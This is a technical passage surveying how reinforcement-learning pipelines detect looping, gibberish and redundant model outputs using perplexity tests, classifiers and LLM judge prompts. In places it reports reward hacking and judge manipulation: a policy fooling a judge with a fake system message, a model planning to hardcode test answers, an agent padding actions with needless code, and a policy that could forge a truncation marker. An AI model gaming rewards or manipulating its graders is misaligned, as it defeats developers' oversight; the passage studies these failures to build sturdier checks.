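When training a maths model in *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) replaced a rollout's reward with −1 if the rollout contained repeated n-grams, exceeded a maximum length, mixed languages or contained garbled characters. They also saw the policy produce text that was fluent but semantically irregular, while its entropy, the spread of its probabilities over possible next tokens, rose sharply. In response, they added further rules for low-quality text and a filter based on perplexity, which is high for gibberish because each token is improbable given the ones before it.

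Hou and colleagues credit the penalties as a whole with preventing collapse, so it is unclear how much the perplexity filter contributed. Training also often collapsed after a few steps when the sampling temperature was 1.0 or below, where the policy picks its most likely tokens more often. Hou and colleagues suggest that once a policy starts writing loops or nonsense at these temperatures, it rarely samples a coherent answer that could help it recover.

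A filter for high perplexity won't catch loops. In the *ShortOPD* experiments, the original model's average negative log-probability was 0.68 on ordinary tokens (a perplexity of 1.97) and 0.00003 on tokens inside a loop (a perplexity of 1.00003), so the looped text was more predictable to the model than ordinary text.

MiniMax-M1's test for loops stops generation after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99. The developers had found simple string matching ineffective because the repetition took too many forms. Once a model is in a loop, however, the probability of each token rises sharply, whatever form the repetition takes. The engine that generates the rollout already computes these probabilities, so the test needs little more than a counter.

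The threshold is very conservative. Suppose that each token in a predictable passage independently has a 99% chance of exceeding 0.99. The chance that all the tokens in a given run of 3,000 exceed it is then 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion. In practice, a false alarm would require something like copying a very long file word for word. However, every loop runs for at least 3,000 tokens before it is stopped, and one less probable token restarts the count. With an output limit of 40,000 tokens, and later 80,000, stopping there still avoids most of the tokens that an early loop would otherwise generate.

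The counter cannot detect gibberish. When the developers raised the output limit, the later parts of long outputs became garbled and perplexity rose. They traced this to failed rollouts, which lengthened faster than successful ones and so dominated the updates to later parts of the text. Early stopping kept loops from using up the available length, but they also had to change the loss and limit the size of the updates.

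Training can also use token probabilities through a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses this penalty to keep a model that writes attack prompts from producing gibberish. Strengthening the penalty made the prompts much less effective, because it kept the prompt-writing model close to a reference model that might be poor at the task.

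### Language identification and gibberish classifiers

A language identifier is a small classifier that returns a text's most likely language and a confidence score. It would probably catch many of the half-Chinese forecasts that Turtel and colleagues' model wrote. Gurgurov and colleagues used one, fastText, in the reward and to clean their data. After reinforcement learning, their models reasoned in the intended language 100% of the time, up from between 72.5% and 96.5%. They also measured this with fastText, so the figure shows only that the classifier recognized the intended language, not that the text made sense.

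For the data, they first removed code, formulas and web addresses and then checked the language of the question, the reasoning and the answer separately. They discarded a text in the wrong language only if the prompt was in the expected language and did not request another one, because discarding on language alone would have deleted every translation exercise.

A gibberish classifier is a small model fine-tuned on examples of clean text and nonsense. It returns the probability that a new text is nonsense. In principle it can recognise a jumble of ordinary words in one language with no repeats, which the other tests handle poorly. But it depends on its training examples, and a classifier trained on prose might well mistake a formula or a line of code for nonsense.

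Classifiers built for other purposes are poor at detecting degenerate text. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited models to stop them from giving harmful answers, and some of the edited models answered with "Car. Car. Car." Safety classifiers typically do not detect such output, so it passed as a safe response and the edit looked successful. The researchers had to add a separate repetition detector.

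### What the tests miss and what they wrongly flag

A policy can stop triggering a loop test by getting worse. *ShortOPD* shows this by removing layers from a 36-layer model. With nine layers removed, 84% of the model's answers ended in loops. With more than about 13 removed, the measured rate fell sharply because the model could no longer write anything coherent enough to repeat. The variety of its word pairs (1 minus Repetition-2) moved back towards that of random text. A falling repetition rate therefore indicates improvement only if perplexity or accuracy confirms it.

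Paraphrased repetition gets past all the tests described so far, as the ticket example in the table suggests. Comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, might catch it. Hong and colleagues use embeddings alongside n-gram overlap to reward prompts that differ from earlier ones, because overlap captures only the form of the text. Comparing embeddings within one answer could find sentences with nearly the same meaning, but it could not determine whether the second sentence was padding or a useful check of the first.

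Fluent nonsense is even harder for these tests to detect. "My analysis shows this is correct" has no repeats, is in one language and uses common phrases, so even its perplexity is probably low. The tests also mostly can't detect irrelevance, because they generally don't use the question. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" gets the same Repetition-2 whether the question was about Paris or the price of three tickets. Perplexity calculated with the question as context might differ between the two cases, but it would also penalise a correct but surprising answer.

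Rules also tend to cover only the failures that someone has already seen. The model that translated Gurgurov and colleagues' data sometimes copied its own instructions into the text. A search for literal phrases from the instructions missed many cases because the model had translated or garbled them. A rule based on the shape of the instruction list found 30.4% more cases, but the researchers could write it only because they knew what the list looked like.

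False alarms come from text that repeats for a good reason, such as tables that reuse symbols, code that reuses whole lines, proofs that go through similar cases and songs with refrains. The usual protection is a high threshold. Dong and colleagues flag only extreme repetition, to spare natural and stylistic repetition. Gurgurov and colleagues require 30 identical tokens in a row or 15 identical n-grams, unless the compression test applies.

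To see how often their checks raised false alarms, Gurgurov and colleagues ran the full set on the original English texts, about a quarter of which were mathematical and 8% code. 97.2% of the texts passed, so false alarms affected at most 2.8%, and presumably fewer, since some of the flagged texts were probably defective. However, the texts had already been through a quality filter, unlike the rollouts of a policy in training.

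### Cheap test first, judge second

Tests without a judge take little compute and handle extreme cases well, but they handle meaning badly, so it is natural to run them first and send what passes to a degeneration judge. The hybrid scorer in *From Accuracy to Robustness* also ran a program before its judge.

In *POLARIS*, the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, cost about $60 per training run, compared with about $400 for computing. A run involved up to 7,680 stories, so each verdict cost around a cent or less. At that price, judging the 3.7 million rollouts in the run in which the model exploited the fine-tuned maths judge would have cost roughly $30,000. A yes-or-no verdict on a short answer should be far cheaper than a detailed review of a story, but the total cost still grows with the number of rollouts.

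The savings from a first stage depend on the length of the rollouts it removes, because the price of a call to the judge depends on the length of the text. If 5% of rollouts are loops, removing them saves only 5% of the calls. But if each loop runs to a limit of 16,384 tokens and the other rollouts average 1,000, the loops account for 46% of the tokens that the judge would have to read. In *POLARIS*, the formula multiplies the judge's score by zero when a story is nearly blank or badly repetitive, so a program could skip the call for those stories without changing the reward.

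The first stage also protects the judge, because a program can remove a long run of random characters before any language model reads it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, such a string disrupted one scoring judge's reasoning.

A developer could avoid many more judge calls by reversing the roles, so that a sensitive but simple test flags suspicious rollouts and the judge reads only those. If the test flags 5% of rollouts, this eliminates 95% of the calls. But the test would rarely flag paraphrased repetition or fluent nonsense, so the judge would rarely see the cases where it is most needed. To catch them, the judge has to read every rollout that the first stage doesn't reject, or at least a random sample of those rollouts.

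The first stage should then reject only extreme cases, because no later stage can restore a rollout it wrongly rejects. It can reject a rollout that repeats one token 3,000 times, but it should send the proof with ten similar cases to the judge.

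## Prompting a judge to flag loops and gibberish

A degeneration judge reads the rollouts that pass the low-compute tests. Whoever writes its prompt has to decide what the judge receives, what counts as broken, what it should not flag and how it reports a verdict. Five published prompts differ in these choices. Researchers used all five to evaluate outputs, not to supply a training reward, so we can only infer how well they would work in training.

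### Where the prompts come from

In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty meant to prevent loops while a model writes. It makes a token less likely if it would continue a string that already appeared in the recent text. They counted the remaining loops by giving each answer to GPT-4o with a four-sentence prompt and by searching the text for exact repeats. By this measure, two open reasoning models almost never looped under the new penalty. With a standard repetition penalty, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures.

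In *Reasoning Quality Matters*, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a search model that writes short reasoning about a query or document before turning it into an embedding. The embedding model they started from could no longer write, and three LLM judges each flagged more than 99.9% of its outputs as degenerate. After fine-tuning, the judges flagged between 2.8% and 3.9%. A later training stage used GRPO, but its rewards came from the embeddings and a relevance model, not from these judges.

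In *Time-Anchored Diffusion Language Models*, Paul, Rout and colleagues (2026) worked on models that draft a whole block of text and refine it over many steps. To save time, they let the model reuse the output of its largest component for several steps, which can corrupt the text. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge to measure how often this happened.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, used GRPO to train one model to invent tasks and another to answer them. The reward came from a reward model that they kept updating on pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair should be better because of how it was produced. Outside the training loop, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to pick the better answer in each pair and separately flag any degenerate answer.

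The fifth prompt asks for a coherence score from 0 to 100. Betley and colleagues used it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of models that gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. GPT-4o scored each answer, and the researchers dropped those below 50 so that garbled text would not distort their results.

| | Ginart and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Paul and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Betley and colleagues |
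|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge receives | Output only | Source text and output | Question and output | Question and two outputs | Question and output |
| Loops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Gibberish | No | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Empty output | No | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Cut-off ending | No | Exempt | Exempt | Yes | Not named |
| Off the question | No | Exempt | Exempt | Only an echoed question | Yes |
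| Verdict | True or false | True or false | Two labels: true, false or null | Winner, plus a flag for each output | 0 to 100 |
| Evidence | None | Up to 120 characters | Quoted excerpts and a reason | One sentence | None |

### What the judge receives

Giving the judge only the output keeps the call short, and it works for exam questions, where nobody asks for repetition. But a judge that isn't shown the question cannot tell a loop from a refrain that the user requested. Ginart and colleagues mention that their penalty might do harm when a user wants the letter "a" 100 times, and their judge would have the same problem.

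None of the prompts includes a reference answer, which a degeneration judge doesn't need.

A rollout can also contain instructions, perhaps because the policy has learned that they earn reward. Lyu and colleagues' fake system message, for instance, sometimes fooled a small scoring judge. Gong and colleagues, like Paul and colleagues, tell the judge to treat the question and the output as data and to follow no instructions inside them, but a judge may still follow them. Fixing the format of the verdict doesn't solve this, because a manipulated judge can still return a well-formed "false".

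Chu and colleagues count leaked role markers such as "system:" and leaked grading instructions as degeneration, so their judge should flag an answer that poses as a system message. They don't tell the judge to ignore instructions in the answer. A judge that merely ignores them would probably pass the answer, since the text is readable. For training, it seems sensible to have the judge ignore the instructions and also flag the answer, though this will cause some false alarms when the task is to write a chat log or a marking scheme.

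Long rollouts are expensive to judge, so a developer may show the judge only the first part, which may end mid-sentence. Chu and colleagues count stopping mid-sentence as a fault when the model does it, so they tell the judge that the marker "...[TRUNCATED]" at the end of an answer is "OUR display cutoff" and should not be penalized.

Shortening a response and marking the cut is good enough for evaluation, but it has two weaknesses in training. First, the judge can't detect a loop that starts after the cut. In the *ROSS* example, hundreds of boxed answers followed the correct derivation, so a cut in the wrong place would leave a clean answer. Showing the judge both the beginning and the end would help. Second, the policy could learn to write the marker itself, which would make an unfinished answer look like a shortened one. A separate field where the program records whether it shortened the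 text would be harder to imitate.

Gong et al. and Paul et al. avoid the confusion by not counting a cut-off ending as a fault. A rollout that hits the token limit halfway through a sound derivation therefore passes, which is reasonable if the reward already deals with length or missing answers.

### What counts as broken

Ginart and colleagues define a loop as repetition that looks like a language model malfunctioning, which excludes text that is "merely repetitive". This definition leaves a lot to the judge's discretion, but it can cover forms of looping that nobody thought to describe. One such form appeared in their own runs under a frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely each time it occurs. The model repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to another and repeated that. A rule that looks for a fixed cycle could miss the overall pattern, while a language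 model may well recognise it as a malfunction. However, two judges can disagree about what counts as a loop, and the prompt gives no criterion for resolving the disagreement.

The search for exact repeats has a more definite criterion, which is any string of length three or more that occurs at least 20 times. On its own, this is a weak test for long texts. If the length is in characters and the copies need not be adjacent, the word "the" would trigger it in almost any long solution. Even a three-token phrase might recur 20 times in 24,000 tokens, the limit in these experiments. Ginart and colleagues call the combination dual verification, which suggests that both tests had to agree. If so, the search could prevent a false flag when the judge wrongly reported a loop in a short answer, but in long answers the result probably depended mostly on the judge.

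Neither test checks for gibberish, although the penalties under study can cause it. Ginart and colleagues point out that a strong penalty eventually suppresses common tokens that any text needs. A model could therefore loop less because it writes worse, as happened when *ShortOPD* removed too many layers. Ginart and colleagues also report accuracy, which guards against this, but a training filter would need a separate label for gibberish.

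Gong and colleagues put three faults under one label:

1. sustained mechanical repetition of words, phrases, sentences or fragments
2. garbling so substantial that it prevents normal reading
3. no substantive text once the judge ignores whitespace and serialization markers, which are presumably symbols such as braces that structure data

The third condition would probably catch the lone "{" that several scoring judges accepted. "Thought Process:" is harder to classify because it isn't empty and the prompt exempts short outputs, but a heading with nothing under it is hardly substantive. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy wrote almost nothing else, so a prompt for training should mention bare headings explicitly.

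Paul and colleagues separate incoherence from loops. Incoherence means a "sustained, unmistakable breakdown" into writing that nobody can understand, such as "disconnected phrases" or a jumble of words and symbols. A loop means the response is stuck on the same text or reasoning "without meaningful progress". Progress is a better criterion than similarity because it avoids flagging a brute-force search that reuses one template for every number it tries. But it is harder to apply, because the judge has to follow the reasoning well enough to notice that it has stopped advancing.

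Their prompt has no condition for empty outputs and exempts incomplete ones, so a blank answer would probably pass. This hardly matters in their evaluation, because a blank answer also lowers accuracy. In reinforcement learning, the prompt would miss the collapse onto empty outputs that Li, Wu and Liu found. A word count would catch blank answers with almost no extra compute.

Chu and colleagues' prompt lists loops, empty and near-empty outputs, echoed questions, leaked instructions and cut-off endings as faults, but not gibberish. A garbled answer would presumably lose the comparison with a readable one, but the judge would have to decide without guidance whether to set the flag.

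The prompts differ most over irrelevance. Under the first three definitions, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" is a sound output whatever the question was. Gong and colleagues allow this because they measure separately whether the reasoning helps a search, so their flag marks only failures in the writing itself. Chu and colleagues count one kind of irrelevance, repeating the question instead of answering it, which the judge can recognise by comparing the output with the question. Under the 0 to 100 scale, an answer loses points if the model seems not to have understood the question. The Eiffel Tower sentence and a string of random words could then get the same low score, and the developer could not tell from the score whether the policy was producing irrelevant text or gibberish.

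### What the judge should leave alone

Much of the text in the longer prompts tells the judge not to flag sound outputs. Paul and colleagues exempt ordinary verification, repeated variables, restated equations and systematic case analysis, so the proof that checks ten similar cases should pass. Gong and colleagues exempt, among other things, structured lists, code, formulas, short outputs, multilingual text and minor grammatical errors. The proof is less certain to pass under their prompt, because a judge could read it as either a structured list or mechanical repetition.

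An exemption can also excuse a real fault that resembles the exempted text. For example, the half-Chinese forecast about Patrick Mahomes from Turtel and colleagues has a minor grammatical error, a missing verb in its first sentence, and otherwise its only fault is that it mixes languages. Gong and colleagues exempt both minor grammatical errors and multilingual text, though a judge might still flag the whole forecast as too garbled to read. Exempting multilingual text makes sense for a search model that has to write in the language of its input. For a policy that should answer in English, it would be safer to exempt only the languages that the question calls for.

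Code needs similar care because programs repeat lines and symbols for good reasons, but the agent in *Gaia2* won reward by filling its actions with needlessly complex code. If the prompt exempts all code, the judge may pass such an answer. A narrower exemption would cover only the repetition that ordinary code requires.

Terse notes are perhaps the hardest case. Reasoning models often drop articles and verbs when they work something out. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied a version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. One of its notes reads "Time low. Maybe accept hack: implement always answer as 1?" Despite the poor grammar, a reader can tell that the model is running out of time and considering a function that always returns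 1. Gong and colleagues' exemption for minor grammatical errors would probably cover this note. Paul and colleagues' prompt is riskier, because the judge could mistake a page of such notes for "disconnected phrases". If the judge flagged them during training, the policy would learn to write longer reasoning that made no more sense.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered the model away from cheating by changing its internal activations. Strong changes of this kind can garble the output, so they had to tell terse text from damaged text themselves. At the strength that stopped the cheating, they found no substantial incoherence and only rare, localized disruptions. They also measured each token's surprisal under the same model without steering, and flagged a response if more than 1% of its reasoning tokens had a surprisal above 10 nats (a probability below about 1 in 22,000). They flagged only one of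 64 responses.

Surprisal measures how unusual a text is, and a coherent text can be unusual too. Still, measuring a rollout's surprisal under the starting policy would be a useful check on a degeneration judge. If the starting policy often writes in notes, its notes will have low surprisal. When the judge flags a rollout as gibberish but the starting policy assigns high probability to nearly every token, the judge may well have mistaken a terse note for gibberish. The check does not work for loops, because their tokens are also highly predictable.

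None of the five prompts mentions terse notes by name. A training prompt could tell the judge to pass any note it can restate as a full sentence, and could include one or two examples from the policy's own reasoning. The risk is that a capable judge will find meaning in almost anything. The scoring judge, for example, described a bare symbol as a set containing 0.3.

### The form of the verdict

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to use, but its threshold is set by the wording of the prompt. Gong and colleagues require a "clear generation failure", and Paul and colleagues require an unmistakable one. This wording reduces false alarms but lets mild cases through. To make the judge stricter, a developer has to rewrite the prompt and run the judge again. With a score from 0 to 100, the developer can move the cut-off from 50 to 70 without rerunning the judge.

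If a judge's score goes straight into a GRPO reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a small difference, which may be noise, into a full-sized update. Suppose the judge gives four of eight otherwise equally good rollouts a coherence score of 90 and the other four 92. The mean is 91 and the sample standard deviation is 1.07, so the advantages are −0.94 and +0.94, the same as for wrong and right answers in an evenly split group. A cut-off prevents this but turns the score back into a yes-or-no judgement.

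Separate labels for loops and gibberish preserve information that a single label loses. A developer who sees loops increase might lower the token limit or change the sampling temperature, while an increase in gibberish might point to unstable updates. Paul and colleagues ask the judge for two labels but report only the share of responses with either fault. The separate labels remain available for diagnosis, but they require a longer prompt and one more decision that the judge can get wrong.

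Their judge may also return null when it can't confidently distinguish degeneration from valid technical content. In an evaluation, this records the uncertainty instead of forcing a guess, and a person can read the unclear cases. A training run, however, has to assign a reward immediately. Counting null as a pass means the policy can earn reward for text that confuses the judge, while counting it as a flag may penalize difficult mathematics. Malformed verdicts raise the same problem. Gong and colleagues calculate their rates from valid evaluations only, but in training, a rollout that causes a malformed verdict still needs a reward, and treating it as a pass would reward the policy for breaking the judge.

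Gong and colleagues tell the judge to ignore correctness. Paul and colleagues do too, and add that a correct final answer does not cancel degeneration elsewhere. They tested the unmodified diffusion model on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. When it refreshed its largest component every third step instead of every second, accuracy stayed at 44.4%, but the share of corrupted responses rose from 15.6% to 37.8%. Scoring only the final answers would have missed this increase.

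Chu and colleagues don't completely separate flagging degeneration from choosing a winner. The judge sets the flags "independently of who wins", but the prompt also says that degeneration "loses heavily" in the comparison. The flags are still useful because the judge must always name a winner, so when both answers are loops, only the flags can show that neither was good. But a developer who based the training reward on the comparison and also subtracted a penalty for the flag would punish the same fault twice.

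People can check the evidence a judge gives for a flag. Paul and colleagues ask the judge to quote the response and, for a loop, to explain why the repeated spans add no progress. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence occurs in the rollout and count how often, which would reveal invented evidence. But quoting gibberish is risky, because random characters can confuse a judge. The scoring judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness* had trouble with them. Gong and colleagues limit the evidence to 120 characters and ask the judge to name one repeated unit instead of reproducing the whole loop, so the judge has less broken text to copy.

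All three prompts that ask for evidence put it after the verdict in the output format. A language model writes from left to right, so unless the judge reasons beforehand, the evidence can only justify a decision it has already made. Putting the evidence first might improve the verdict, but it would require the judge to write something about every sound rollout, whereas Gong and colleagues' judge leaves the field empty when it has nothing to report.

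### One answer under two prompts

The example below is invented, and the verdicts come from reading the prompts, not from an experiment. The question is "A ticket costs 14 euros. What do three tickets cost, and how much change is left from 50 euros?" The policy writes:

"Each ticket costs 14 euros, so three cost 42 euros. For the change, I subtract 42 from 50. For the change, I subtract 42 from"

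The first half of the answer is right, but the second half begins to loop, and the output stops before it gives the change of 8 euros.

| Feature | Gong and colleagues' prompt | Paul and colleagues' prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct price of 42 euros | The judge ignores correctness | The judge ignores correctness |
| Repeated sentence | Two copies and a fragment are closer to exempt "short repetition" than to sustained repetition | The text repeats and makes no progress towards the change |
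| Unfinished last sentence | Exempt | Exempt |
| Missing change | Not a fault | Not a fault |
| Likely verdict | Not degenerate | Repetition loop, but not incoherent |

The other definitions of a loop don't determine whether this answer contains one. Under Ginart and colleagues' method, the answer would pass if both tests had to agree to flag it, because no string occurs 20 times. Chu and colleagues' judge should flag it for the cut-off ending alone, whether or not it classifies the repetition as a loop.

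All four would probably flag the answer if the policy had written the sentence another hundred times. They disagree only about how soon repetition counts as a loop, so a developer who wants consistent verdicts could set a threshold in the prompt, such as three full copies in a row with nothing new between them. A program could count exact copies like these.

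## Prompting a judge to detect redundant and irrelevant content

A program can count exact copies of a sentence, but not paraphrases. To find those, a judge has to decide whether a sentence adds information, which depends on the question and the rest of the answer. "Three tickets cost 42 euros" is a good answer to a question about the price, but it is redundant directly after "The total for three is 42 euros". At the end of a two-page calculation, it may be useful again because it saves the reader from searching for the number. Whether a sentence is irrelevant depends even more on the question.

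Four published prompts deal with redundancy in different ways. As with the prompts for loops and gibberish, the researchers used them mainly for evaluation.

### What the judge compares

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) evaluated the reports that commercial AI systems write after searching the web in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*. These systems often reuse a few sources in several sections with slightly different phrasing, and a judge that reads a whole report often misses the overlap. Fan and colleagues therefore split each report into paragraphs and had GPT-4o compare them two at a time. GPT-4o scored each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means almost no repetition, and the report's score was the average over all pairs.

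A judge can compare two paragraphs more easily than it can search thousands of tokens for an overlap, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of paragraphs. Twenty paragraphs form 190 pairs, and Fan and colleagues judged at most 30 pairs per report. If a twenty-paragraph report contains one duplicate pair and the 30 judged pairs are a random sample, the judge has a 16% chance of seeing the duplicate.

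The average can also be high when much of a report is redundant. Suppose a 20-paragraph report consists of ten paragraphs that each appear twice. Half the report is redundant, but only 10 of the 190 pairs of paragraphs are duplicates. If those pairs score 0 and the others score 4, the average is 3.79. That is better than any of the four systems in the study, which ranged from 3.15 for Gemini to 3.71 for Perplexity. For a training filter, it would be better to compare each paragraph with all earlier ones and keep its lowest score, which would be 0 for each of the ten repeats.

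On 120 reports, the judge's scores differed from the mean score of three human experts by an average of 0.31 points, more than half the gap between Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers had adjusted the prompt to match the experts on these same reports, so the error on new ones may be larger. Averaging over 100 reports can still distinguish two systems, but each training reward depends on the score of a single rollout.

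The other three prompts give the judge a whole answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests models that can answer either directly or after a separate reasoning phase. Its judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, receives the question, an image and the answer, and marks repetition as 0 or 1. It also marks three other faults, including reasoning that leaks into the answer. This takes one call per answer, however many paragraphs the answer has.

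In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) studied a way to change a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its internal activations. In one task, they told a model to repeat the first sentence of its answer continuously, then steered it towards answering normally. GPT-5 mini, which scored the results from 0 to 2, was given the original question without the instruction to repeat. If it had been given that instruction, it might reasonably have treated the repetition as what the user wanted.

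### What counts as a repeat

Hsu and colleagues use the narrowest definition. Their judge flags "unnecessary verbatim repetition" of sentences or blocks of text, except for templates reused in lists and tables. This suits their experiment, in which the unsteered model copies its own first sentence, but it doesn't cover paraphrases. A program that searches for duplicate sentences could catch much of the same repetition.

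Wang and colleagues also count paraphrases as repetition. Their judge should flag an answer if it keeps returning to the same conclusion, if its paragraphs merely reword one another, or if it restates the same information in an analysis, a verification, a summary and a final answer. In their example, the answer gives a painting's title and artist in a heading and then again in a list of basic information. The judge should not flag limited repetition for emphasis, lists whose items differ in substance, a single useful correction, or length alone. The repetition has to clearly harm the answer's efficiency, readability or quality, and the judge still has to decide when it does.

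Fan and colleagues use an even wider definition. Two paragraphs overlap if they share a viewpoint, an example, a piece of data or a source, or if they reach essentially the same conclusion in different words. A paragraph that extends another is acceptable. The prompt is inconsistent about examples, though. Its rules allow one example to be used to explain two different concepts, but in one of its sample verdicts, two paragraphs lose a point because both mention the Boston Marathon, although one is about physical endurance and the other about mental resilience. A judge could follow either the rule or the sample. If it follows the sample during training, it could penalize a policy for reusing an example, which often makes a long explanation easier to follow.

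### Evidence before a high score

Judges also tend to confuse length with redundancy. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, encountered this problem when they tried to automatically improve a judge's prompt so that its ratings would match human ones. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, rated the verbosity of answers from 0 to 4. After each round of ten answers, it described how it had made its decisions, and Claude Opus 4.6 used this description to revise the prompt.

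The first revision told the judge to start by estimating the answer's length and to give a 3 to long lists or several paragraphs. The judge then gave a 4 to some long answers that people had rated 2. The next revision made 2 the default and stated that length alone does not make an answer verbose, but the judge still scored some useful long answers too high. Opus then allowed a 3 or 4 only if the judge could point to specific sentences that repeated earlier information. In the next round, the judge broke this rule by giving a 3 to an answer it described as long but not overly repetitive. The final version requires the judge to give a 2, regardless of length, unless it identifies at least two places that restate the same information.

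The judge could break the rule because nothing enforced it. The output format asks for a score, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason, in that order, but not for the repeated passages. A developer could add a field for two quotations and have a program lower any score of 3 or 4 to 2 if it can't find both quotations in the answer. The program couldn't tell whether the two passages mean the same thing, but a person could quickly check a sample.

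On 75 new answers, the final prompt had a mean squared error of 0.613, or a typical error of about 0.8 points. This is weak evidence that the judge had become better at detecting redundancy. The human ratings clustered around 1 and 2, so a rule that makes high scores rare would reduce the error even if the judge was no better at recognising repetition.

The final rule also gives a low score to non-repetitive padding. Under this rule, an answer with ten irrelevant facts, each stated once, should get a 2. In a parallel run with the same model before fine-tuning, Opus wrote a broader rule that also allowed a high score for sentences "completely irrelevant to the user's question", which is closer to what a training filter needs.

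### Closing summaries and irrelevant facts

A closing summary repeats earlier content on purpose, so each definition of redundancy needs to allow for it. Fan and colleagues exclude the first and last paragraphs from the comparison because some repetition is acceptable in an introduction or conclusion. This exempts useless summaries too, and a policy in training could move its padding into the last paragraph.

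Wang and colleagues make a more limited exception, allowing one concluding restatement that "naturally connects the reasoning to the final answer". If the answer has already restated its result in a verification section, the judge may flag the summary as redundant.

The final prompt from Zeng and colleagues makes no exception for useful summaries. A summary repeats information from the passage it summarizes, so a judge that follows the prompt's rule on repeated information literally would give even a useful summary a 3. Under the definition that Hsu and colleagues use, a summary passes as long as it doesn't copy whole sentences needlessly.

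None of the four prompts has a separate label for irrelevance. The closest is Wang and colleagues' "performative reasoning" label, for analysis that appears to support a conclusion but doesn't. For example, a model might identify a person in a picture and then fill the answer with biography that doesn't explain how the picture shows who it is. The label wouldn't cover an irrelevant fact that isn't presented as evidence. In Hsu and colleagues' prompt, slightly off-topic answers and incomplete answers both score 1 out of 2, so the score doesn't show which fault the judge found.

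### A train fare under four definitions

The following example is invented, and the verdicts come from reading the prompts. A user writes: "Three of us are taking the train. Tickets cost 14 euros each, with 10% off for groups, and seat reservations cost 3 euros each. What is the total, and what is left from 60 euros? Please finish with one line that I can send to my friends." The policy answers in five paragraphs:

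1. "The total has two parts, the discounted tickets and the seat reservations. Subtracting it from 60 euros gives the amount left."
2. "Three tickets at 14 euros each cost 42 euros. The group discount of 10% takes off 4.20 euros, so you pay 37.80 euros for the tickets."
3. "In other words, travelling as a group brings the ticket price down from 42 euros to 37.80 euros. Thanks to the discount, the three of you save 4.20 euros."
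4. "Seat reservations cost 3 euros each, which adds 9 euros and makes the total 46.80 euros. That leaves 13.20 euros from your 60 euros. The first public railway to use steam locomotives opened in England in 1825."
5. "Here is the line for your friends: The train costs 46.80 euros for the three of us, made up of 37.80 euros for tickets and 9 euros for seats, so 13.20 euros of our 60 euros will be left."

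The third paragraph is a paraphrased repeat, the sentence about 1825 is irrelevant, and the last paragraph is a recap that the user asked for.

| Definition | Paraphrased repeat | Railway fact | Requested recap | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Scores about 1 against paragraph 2 | No effect | Left out of the comparison | Average of 3.0 out of 4 over three pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Counts as repetition | No effect | Allowed | Marked as repetitive |
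| Zeng and colleagues | Supplies the two places that the rule requires | No effect | Could also count as a repeat | Verbosity of 3 out of 4 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Passes, because it is not verbatim | Slightly off topic | Passes | 1 out of 2 |

Three of the definitions flag the repeat but not the railway fact, and the fourth does the opposite. If the policy deleted the third paragraph, the first two definitions would flag nothing. The third definition's result might not change, because the total and the amount left would still appear in both the fourth and the last paragraph. A judge given the question might not penalize this repetition, since the user asked for the recap. The judge that compares pairs of paragraphs isn't given the question, so the recap escapes a penalty only because the last paragraph is excluded. That exclusion would still protect the recap if the user had asked for it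 at the start of a longer answer and for something else at the end, but a recap in the middle would lose points.

For training, a prompt could ask the judge to name, for each sentence in the answer, either the part of the question it helps to answer or the earlier sentence it repeats. The judge would match the recap to the user's request, the third paragraph to the second, and the railway fact to nothing. This idea is untested, and it would take a lot of compute for long answers because the judge must write about every sentence. It also needs an exception for sentences that help the reader follow the answer, such as those in the opening paragraph here.

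### How often people find answers redundant

*When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. It compared the human answer each asker had accepted with an answer from one of four language models. Human engineers flagged 65.7% of the model answers as redundant and 69.1% as verbose. For the accepted human answers, the figures were 4.4% and 5.8%.

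Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience labelled the answers, with a single engineer judging each question. A second person relabelled a subset, with average agreement of 91.5% across redundancy, verbosity and two other measures. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have widened the gap. Each human answer had also been accepted by the person who asked the question, and other human answers on the site may well be more redundant.

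The definition of redundancy matters just as much. Hu and colleagues counted repeated, overlapping or off-topic material in the main part of an answer, and the redundancy they found typically included several alternative solutions. A second fix for a bug doesn't repeat the first, and it may help if the cause is uncertain. Their figure therefore measures how often models offer more than an engineer wants, not just how often they repeat themselves.

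Wang and colleagues found far less repetition under their stricter definition. Across 25 models, each tested with and without a reasoning phase, their judge flagged an average of 8.49% of answers, even though they chose prompts that tend to provoke such faults. The rate varied greatly between models. Without a reasoning phase, it was 0.42% for GPT-5.5 and 16.79% for Qwen3.7-Max.

Hu and colleagues also built a system that shortens answers, but its strict definition can make it remove something useful. For a question about a compilation error, a model's answer explained two separate fixes and then gave a block of corrected code that contained both. The system kept the explanations and deleted the code because it added no new fix, but an engineer might have preferred the code, which was ready to copy. The system's rules for background material also delete closing summaries, so it might remove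 the line for the user's friends in the train example.

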